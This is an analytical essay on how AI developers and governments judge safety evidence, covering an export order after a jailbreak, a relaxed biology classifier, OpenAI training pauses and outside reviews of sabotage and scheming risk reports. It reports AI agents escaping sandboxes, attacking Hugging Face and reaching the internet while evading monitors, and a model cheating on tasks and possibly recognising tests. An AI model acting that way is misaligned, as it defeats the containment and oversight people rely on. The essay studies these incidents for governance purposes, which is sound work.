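CAISI's role in the wider government response is also unclear. An executive order in early June had spread responsibility for testing new models across several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In late June, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not talk to other agencies. The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views. If Ball's information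 was correct, CAISI may have had little time for its tests.

The Commerce Department said very little publicly about this. Lutnick wrote on X that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, to ensure alignment across the government and strengthen American leadership in AI. He did not give any test results or say what Fable 5 had to achieve.

#### The missing standard

Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. He expected officials to keep refusing until they had a standard that made them feel safe. Instead, they lifted the order within days, without publishing the standard he had asked for. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting but called the episode a lesson in "the risks of ad hoc, transactional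 policymaking".

Sacks had at least described an informal condition: the model could return once Anthropic fixed the security problem. But fixing it could mean blocking the exact technique in Amazon's report, which Anthropic did, or blocking anything similar, which is far harder and which no published test addressed.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also argued that recalling a widely used model on those grounds would, if applied to everyone, stop all new releases by frontier developers, because every safeguard in the industry is open to some jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that was transparent,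 fair and "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic argued that no model could stay on the market under the government's standard for a recall. That is true if any narrow bypass justifies a recall. But officials claimed they were acting on a bypass that unlocked Mythos-level hacking, and a rule limited to such bypasses would apply to far fewer models. The department has not published its standard, so outsiders can't tell which rule it applied.

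A possible standard came from Anthropic afterwards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it.

Anthropic's tests of weaker models bear mainly on the first criterion. A reviewer using this scale would also have asked for the other three scores before deciding whether to keep the order. The scale has a weakness as a rule for governments, because the companies drafting it would be subject to it. But it would have given both sides the same questions to answer.

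Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to joint work and supply computing power for government tests. These commitments are useful for the next release, but they are not evidence that Fable 5 was safe on 30 June. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He did not name any jailbreak or failure rate that would bring the order back.

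There was even less evidence to support releasing Mythos 5. Anthropic built the new classifier for Fable 5, so the classifier's results don't carry over to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Access was still limited to approved US organisations, and the case for release depended on who those customers were.

In an open letter, more than 100 security professionals had urged the government to consider the order's downsides. They warned that it took the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Ball argued that developers refine safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use their models, which they can't do while a model is offline. Fable 5 was available for three days before the order, so the department could not have learned much from its use.

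### The biology classifier

On 7 August Anthropic relaxed a restriction it had imposed voluntarily, the biology classifier on Fable 5. The company had deliberately made the first version very broad because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It accepted that the broad classifier would frustrate doctors and students. Relaxing it was therefore a planned second step and did not depend on new evidence that biology was less dangerous than the company had thought.

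Anthropic's own assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. In the case of the June jailbreak, by contrast, Anthropic's defence was that weaker models could do the same work. The finding also means that a lack of reported misuse can't be explained by the model being unable to help. Any dangerous request that the new classifier misses could therefore matter.

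To make the new version, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, specifying harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments on the changes. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content (work that could serve either medicine or weapons).

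Ordinary questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so the reported 85% cut in fallbacks (Anthropic's name for handovers to the less capable model) almost entirely reflects ordinary questions. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 requests a week, of which 20 were dangerous. A new version that blocks 1,500 has cut fallbacks by 85%, whether it catches all 20 dangerous requests or only 10. A reviewer would approve the version that catches all 20 and reject the one that catches 10, but she can't distinguish them from the published figure alone.

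The only disclosure about missed requests is the word "generally", which could describe a classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests or one that catches 80%. Anthropic explained in June that it sets its classifiers with a safety margin, blocking some probably harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. In August it narrowed that margin for biology, which should increase misses unless the classifier has also become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it has, and the rewritten rules make that plausible. Running the old and new versions on the same set of dangerous requests, including attempted jailbreaks, would show whether the improvement was large enough to offset the narrower margin. Attackers would learn very little if Anthropic published the percentage each version caught.

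The outside experts commented on the rules. A virologist can judge from them whether a category of question is wrongly allowed or blocked, but not whether the retrained classifier follows the rules or can be tricked. Anthropic did not name any outside body that tested the finished classifier.

Each of Anthropic's two announcements gave only one of the two figures needed to decide how strict a classifier should be. In June, when the government was worried about attackers, the company published a blocking rate for the new cyber classifier and admitted that it would flag more harmless coding requests, but didn't say how many. In August, when users were annoyed by fallbacks, it published the reduction in fallbacks but no blocking rate. One figure is not enough, because it is easy to improve either by making the other worse.

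### OpenAI's training pause and restart

OpenAI's restriction applied to training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The tasks often involve writing and running code, so a capable model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

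The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The pause had not stopped all training, and OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wanted to use smaller runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as intended and accept human oversight.

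Another reason for caution was a new model, Astra. On 7 August OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point while it worked out further protections. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically.

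OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the computing power used for RL on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. Total use in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. This is no problem if the restrictions on Astra were meant to keep it in more secure surroundings, but if they were meant to slow the company's progress, they did much less than the fall in Astra's share suggests. A reviewer assessing a pause should therefore ask what the developer trained instead.

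#### The restart on 28 August

OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. The company wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that it did so after the new safety and security requirements "were put in place". It did not say who made the decision or whether its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed it.

The usual responsibilities were also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

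In August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. It later gave a different reason for restarting, that requirements were in place. Having safeguards in place does not show that they work, and OpenAI published no test of the new training environment with its announcement.

OpenAI did publish encouraging results about Astra. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results support the release of Astra, and OpenAI used them for that purpose. They are less relevant to the restart, because the large run was for future versions of Astra and further training can change how a model behaves. OpenAI also designed and ran the tests itself.

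Under the new monitoring rules, automated systems monitor the models during training and page staff if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. On 18 August, Forlini thought it was difficult to judge whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full account of what went wrong in July.

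#### The September pause

About three weeks after the restart, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again because a research model had reached the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times.

This time OpenAI gave a fuller account of its evidence. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, escaped their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the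 monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort.

The September incident may not have involved the run restarted in August. Still, the incident and the tests that followed give good reason to doubt that OpenAI had secured its research environments well enough by 28 August. Similar tests before the restart might have revealed the same weaknesses. The October record is better because it includes failures as well as repairs, though OpenAI again did the testing and made the decision.

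OpenAI has since set itself stricter requirements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. By November, OpenAI had adopted safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But it is still unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee.

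### Comparing the three decisions

| | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5's biology classifier | OpenAI's largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the measure | Commerce Department | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who supplied the evidence | Amazon, Anthropic and CAISI | Anthropic, with outside comments on the rules | OpenAI |
| Independent tests | CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic | None named | None named |
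| Published evidence | Tests of weaker models; a blocking rate for one technique; CAISI's verdict in Anthropic's words | 85% fewer fallbacks; no rate of dangerous requests missed | New controls and results for Astra; no test of the new training environment |
| What would reverse the decision | Possibly a failure by Anthropic to keep its commitments | No stated condition | No stated condition for the decision itself; staff should pause a run if they can't dismiss a critical alert within 30 minutes |

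The only reported test by an outside body was in the case where the government had imposed the restriction. Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's consent to bring Fable 5 back, so it had a strong reason to let CAISI attack the safeguards. Anthropic could loosen the biology classifier, and OpenAI could restart its run, without anyone's consent. A company that can relax a measure on its own has little reason to pay for a test whose results might count against doing so. Still, either company may hold better evidence than it published, and the decisions may have been right.

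OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the most concrete commitment in the table because staff can recognise what triggers it and know what to do next. Anthropic could write a similar rule for its classifier by choosing a fixed set of dangerous requests, stating the highest share the classifier may miss, and restoring the stricter version if a later test shows it missing more. The Commerce Department could have done the same for Fable 5 by naming the kind of jailbreak that would lead it to reinstate the order.

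## How selective evidence distorts a developer's record

Anthropic's announcement about its biology classifier gave the reduction in fallbacks but not the rate at which the classifier missed dangerous requests. A developer that runs many tests chooses which results a reviewer sees, so the reviewer needs to know what else the developer measured to judge any one figure.

### How true statements can mislead

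The simplest way to mislead with true results is to report only the best one. Suppose a developer writes five versions of a test, each with an independent 30% chance of passing an unsafe system, then runs them all and reports the best result. The chance that an unsafe system fails all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so it has about an 83% chance of passing at least once.

A reviewer learns very little from a pass if the developer ran five versions of a test and reported only the best result. Suppose a safe system passes any one version 95% of the time, an unsafe system passes 30% of the time, and the reviewer starts out thinking the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the developer ran one version and the system passed, she should put the chance that it is safe at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If she knows the pass is the best of five results, the figure falls to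 about 55%, since nearly all safe systems and most unsafe ones would pass at least once. If she learns that the system failed the other four versions, she should be almost certain that it is unsafe. She therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran before she can interpret any of the results.

The 83% figure depends on the five versions being independent. If they all share the same weakness, an unsafe system will pass all of them or fail all of them, and its chance of passing at least one stays near 30%. In practice, the chance would probably be between those two figures.

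A developer can distort its record even with a single test by choosing when to stop. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in ten has only about a 12% chance of blocking 20 in a row. But if testers keep sending requests until it does, they will need about 72 requests on average. The developer can then truthfully report that the classifier blocked 20 consecutive dangerous requests.

The choice of test can also distort the record. A developer that tests its classifier only against jailbreaks already public during training will probably get an excellent result. A 2024 study by Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general capabilities, so a model could look safer simply because it had become more capable.

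Even a developer that reports a complete result can word it favourably. If the old classifier blocked 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the new one blocks 960, the developer can write that the new version still blocks 96%, or that twice as many dangerous requests now get through.

Honest staff can also produce a distorted record. When a system fails a test, engineers have a reason to look for a fault in the test, and sometimes they find one. If they look less closely at the tests the system passed, they will correct more of the errors that made it look dangerous than of the errors that made it look safe.

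### Control over what gets studied and disclosed

Most of these examples concern tests that somebody ran. Companies also influence whether anyone runs a test at all, and how seriously people take the answer. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four kinds of practice. The biology classifier can illustrate each of them:

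- **Information generation** is influence over what research happens and how. The developer never tests the classifier on requests in other languages.
- **Information visibility** is control over who sees the results, inside the company or outside it. The developer runs the test and keeps the result from the reviewer.
- **Perceived credibility** concerns how much people trust the evidence. When a university laboratory reports a way past the classifier, the developer calls the laboratory's method unrealistic.
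- **Information acknowledgement** concerns whether the company recognises a risk at all. Staff discuss the laboratory's finding but never enter it in the company's list of known risks.

A reviewer with legal powers can demand a result that the developer has withheld. Those powers are much less useful if the developer never ran the test, because there is no document to hand over. She would have to order the test or run it herself.

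Ezell and Bucknall argue that firms may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort evidence of risk. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that if companies disclose what suits them, a government that waits for published evidence before acting will tend to neglect the risks companies prefer not to discuss. Their example is Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant for web browsing, which was announced in February 2023 and sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Such a report would have helped other researchers, but publishing it wasn't in the company's public relations interest.

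The argument is sound, though Bing Chat supports only part of it. Microsoft withheld a useful report, but nobody outside the company can say whether it would have been damaging or unremarkable. Casper and colleagues add that some of the bias in the evidence would exist even without secrecy, because harms that are easy to measure get more attention. Researchers can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, for instance, but subtler prejudice in its associations is harder to detect.

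Companies' statements to investors show a similar tilt. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 company filings on AI and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. These filings aren't safety records, and some of the companies may have been positive because they had good news. To measure how much a company has left out, a researcher needs to compare what it disclosed with a fuller set of its files.

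### The antidepressant trials

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including those that went badly. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, with the results published in journals.

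| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 out of 51, or 94%. According to the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs' average effect also looked about 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

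Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had turned them down. Each drug still did better than a placebo when they combined the FDA's data, so selective publication had made the drugs look considerably better than they were but had not made useless drugs look useful. A reviewer who finds that a developer has reported evidence selectively should likewise expect the true risk to be higher than the file suggests, without assuming that the developer's conclusion is wrong.

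The comparison worked because the FDA knew about the trials independently of the journals. Under the European Code, AI developers should provide all relevant evaluation results, but a reviewer without a list of the tests a developer planned can't easily tell whether any results are missing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has made a limited version of this comparison for Anthropic by reading some of the company's unpublished evidence alongside its risk reports. The first of three reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage was very low, meaning that the models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

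METR read the report without its redactions. It also saw an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. In the public version, Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ, and how its internal research is going. METR thought these redactions were justified on balance, because the details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

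METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors can search this text for signs of bad intentions, but that works poorly if training has taught the model to leave them out. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

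Anthropic made many other changes in response to METR's comments. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three and nine. METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low. It also advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers. A company's claim that it found no worrying incidents is much more convincing if the company can show how hard it looked.

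#### March 2026: unmarked omissions

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic said it removed four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five redactions, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

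The more interesting gaps were in the public parts of the report. Anthropic's report mentioned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic gave no score, saying it had no confidence in the results because the model had not shown its full ability. METR asked for the score and learned that it was low. Anthropic then added information about this to its revised report.

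Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan of training tasks for rewards that might encourage power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic manual check of those tasks and found nothing to suggest they were worse than the rest. METR found this reassuring, but a reader of the report would have had no reason to ask about the 4%.

In a third case, the missing information favoured Anthropic. The report expressed concern about how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

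METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major objections to the evidence. One was that the model might recognise when it was being tested, in which case good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR itself had seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. The other was that Anthropic had very limited evidence of what the model couldn't do, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

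Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March, less than three weeks after the original. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. But METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

#### May 2026: the staff survey

The survey was even more important in Anthropic's next risk report, which covered a wider range of dangers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic could no longer establish this with its usual autonomy tests, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of them, so it relied primarily on the answers of 16 employees.

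The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met this threshold. Initially, three of them had answered that replacement was likely and two that it was already possible.

Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Clarifying an unclear answer is reasonable, and METR saw no sign in Anthropic's summaries of these conversations that anyone had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic didn't ask the other 11 whether they too had misunderstood the question. Following up with only the five could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it.

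One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted this person as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold and one gave no direct answer.

The answer options were a more serious problem. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. A 40% chance would be alarming, and the survey couldn't distinguish it from a 1% chance. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

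The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction said that Anthropic would use them to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher risk level in the company's policy. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these issues minor. It had stronger doubts about whether employees can judge such things at all, because it had found in earlier experiments that software developers were poor at estimating how much AI affected their work.

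METR also found two gaps in the reasoning, which a better survey wouldn't have fixed. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that models would automate AI research first. It also considered only full automation, though AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

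METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this largely on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and several months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

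A reviewer without METR's test results might therefore have rejected a conclusion that METR thinks is right. Anthropic could have reduced that danger by publishing what it had sent METR about how staff used the model, along with the examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningfully reassuring, though it would still have needed outside evidence. Without the material, public readers saw an even weaker case than METR did.

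METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to the report's description of improvements to the model's software, so it wrote a second version of its review that assumed these changes. They removed one significant and one minor issue, but METR's main objections to the survey and the reasoning remained.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

METR could put questions to Anthropic, but the six reviewers who wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had little more than the published text. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did about four person-months of work over three months.

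In its case about the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind argued that an AI system would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that the model didn't have the necessary abilities.

#### Missing documents

DeepMind's case lacked several things that a safety engineer would expect. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" or say exactly which system the case covered, such as whether it included the model's tools and memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as a research exercise.

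In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a safety case comes with supporting documents. The reviewers looked for a log of hazards with their causes and consequences, targets for how much risk is tolerable, and an estimate of the risk remaining after all precautions. DeepMind had published none of these, so a reader can't tell whether it has them. The reviewers advise developers who must keep such material confidential to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

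#### Evidence weaker than it looked

DeepMind reported five tests of stealth. The reviewers concluded that only two meaningfully supported its claim and that two others were weak evidence against it. Several of the tests measured overlapping abilities, so the results shouldn't count as five independent findings. The reviewers thought one test measured persuasion more than stealth; in that test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

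The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not shown top human-level stealth on DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weak support for the claim that the model lacked this ability in real use. The decision to deploy a model depends on the claim about real use.

DeepMind also assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and therefore that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It labelled the support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper. Their counterexample was a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024 without anyone needing stealth.

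This is a good objection, although another of their examples is weaker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty code. That loss is well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm.

#### How long a safety case stays valid

DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but it didn't tie that period to anything measurable. The reviewers considered this a fundamental weakness. DeepMind will be working to improve planning, creativity and awareness of context because they make a model more useful, but the same abilities would help a model to scheme. DeepMind's ordinary product development could therefore invalidate the case before anyone writes a new one.

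The reviewers advise developers to state and justify how long their argument is valid, and to name the model version and uses it covers and the level of capability beyond which it no longer applies. Developers should also list events that call for a new assessment, much as the European Code requires, and use near misses and other unusual behaviour to update the estimate of remaining risk between assessments.

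A fixed schedule is a poor substitute for such conditions. Under the European Code's six-month cycle, a case that was valid for four months could expire two months before the next scheduled report. For the biology classifier, the developer could state that the case ends as soon as the classifier is connected to a new model, even if that happens the following week.

### Limits of the outside reviews

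METR's March review contains an error that nobody could have found from Anthropic's published account. METR wrote that all five employees who had given worrying answers later changed them to negative ones. Anthropic disclosed only in correspondence for the next review that one of the five had never directly answered. METR criticised the follow-up in March but still accepted Anthropic's description of how it ended.

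In 2025, METR also couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its checklist. Anthropic agreed and invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, but one volunteer can't reveal much about a large organisation.

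Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. METR reported no attempt to suppress its criticism. It made only one edit during Anthropic's checks, rewording a minor issue in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would at least have noticed if one had never appeared. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions.

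These reviews cover only two developers, both of which had chosen to publish their arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes itself as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own policy. A company with worse evidence would have less reason to publish a detailed report or invite METR to read its files. The flaws in Anthropic's and DeepMind's documents therefore don't show that these companies are more careless than their competitors, and METR's broadly favourable conclusions about Anthropic's models are little evidence about other companies' models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since assessed one type of risk across four companies, all of which took part voluntarily.

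Anthropic doesn't get an outside review of every risk report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, may request one. The commentator thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

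## What a reviewer can infer from silence

METR found the gaps in Anthropic's reports because it asked questions and Anthropic answered them. Other developers may not answer. Suppose a regulator asks the developer of the biology classifier what share of dangerous requests the new version misses, and the developer sends nothing. The regulator might conclude that the share is high, since a developer with a low figure would have been glad to send it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when that conclusion is right.

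### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. He may be vague or say nothing, but he can't lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty.

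Suppose five developers have classifiers that miss 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% of dangerous requests. A reviewer knows these five figures but not which developer has which. If all five published nothing, she would have to assume the average, 7.8%, for each of them. The developer with 1% does better by publishing its result. The average for the remaining four is then 9.5%, so the developer with 3% publishes too. That raises the average to 11.7%, and the developer with 5% publishes. The last two average 15%, so the developer with 10% publishes as well. Only the developer with 20% is still silent, and the reviewer can now infer its figure. Economists call this unravelling.

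A regulator usually deals with one developer at a time, but she can still ask what a developer would do given each possible result, as in Grossman's model, where the seller has no competitors.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies what he calls persuasion games, in which an interested party such as a salesman or a regulated firm chooses what to show a buyer or a regulator. His proof doesn't need the step-by-step process. A seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will settle for an assessment worse than the truth. But a rational buyer's assessments must be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. Every seller therefore gets the assessment that full disclosure would have produced. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

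If reviews worked this way, regulators would need a law against lying but no law requiring disclosure, because developers would disclose everything voluntarily, which they plainly don't. Grossman's buyers would take Anthropic's statement that its new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" to mean the lowest trigger rate that "generally" could honestly describe. That reading seems too harsh, because Anthropic may simply have preferred not to publish the number.

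The argument holds only if the reviewer can check what developers tell her, knows that the evidence exists, and is suspicious enough when she doesn't get it. Disclosure must also be free for developers. Each of these conditions can fail in an AI review.

### Claims that are hard to check

Grossman assumes that anyone can check a seller's statement afterwards at no cost. A count of apples can be checked this way. His example of a claim that can't is a doctor saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", since nobody can say exactly what "best" means. The word "generally" is also too vague to check. A percentage is better, but only if the regulator can run the classifier on the same requests or trusts somebody who has. Otherwise, a developer with a bad classifier can send her the same impressive figure as a developer with a good one. The good developer then gains little by answering, so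 she can't infer much from a developer's silence.

Grossman suggests a warranty for products that are hard to judge. A buyer can't easily tell how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee it against breakdowns. A buyer should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. The developer of the biology classifier could promise to restore the stricter version if an independent test finds that the new one misses more than 2% of dangerous requests. If the developer refused, a reviewer would have reason to be suspicious.

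A guarantee against misuse itself would work less well. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality and that the buyer will notice if it happens. The chance of misuse also depends on how many attackers try, and a successful attack may go unnoticed.

The reviewer also needs to know how bad the worst possible result is. Grossman's buyers know that a box can't hold fewer than zero apples, and the reviewer knows that a classifier can't miss more than 100% of dangerous requests. But if she asks how much damage misuse of a model could cause and gets no answer, she can't get a usable estimate by assuming the worst, because she doesn't know the upper limit.

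### Costs and secrets

Disclosure can take up a developer's staff time, reveal its trade secrets or weaken its security. A simple model shows how much this affects what a reviewer can infer from silence. Let risk be a score from 0 (safest) to 1 (most dangerous), with every value equally likely. Every developer knows its own score and wants the reviewer's estimate of it to be as low as possible.

If publishing is as bad for a developer as a 0.1 rise in the reviewer's estimate of its risk, developers with a risk below 0.8 publish and the others stay silent. The silent developers have an average risk of 0.9, so a developer at exactly 0.8 does equally well either way. If publishing is as bad as a 0.3 rise, every developer above 0.4 stays silent, and the reviewer should estimate their risk at 0.7. Silence is therefore less alarming when publishing is more burdensome, but it is still bad news because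 every silent developer is riskier than every developer that publishes.

That last result holds only if every developer loses the same amount by publishing. A safe developer whose test results would reveal a valuable training method might keep quiet while a riskier one with nothing to protect publishes. A reader who assumed the worst about the passages Anthropic redacted from its report on Opus 4.6 would have been wrong, since those passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

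Most of the drawbacks of disclosing information are much smaller for a developer if only the regulator will see it. The regulator can therefore infer more from a developer's refusal to tell her something privately than from its refusal to publish it, though the developer may still worry about leaks or about a lawyer obtaining the document later.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that the seller's only aim is to make the product look as good as possible. But developers have several audiences, and their staff leave things out for ordinary reasons such as haste. For example, Anthropic made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it probably was when it failed to mention the flaws in its experiments on suspicious side tasks.

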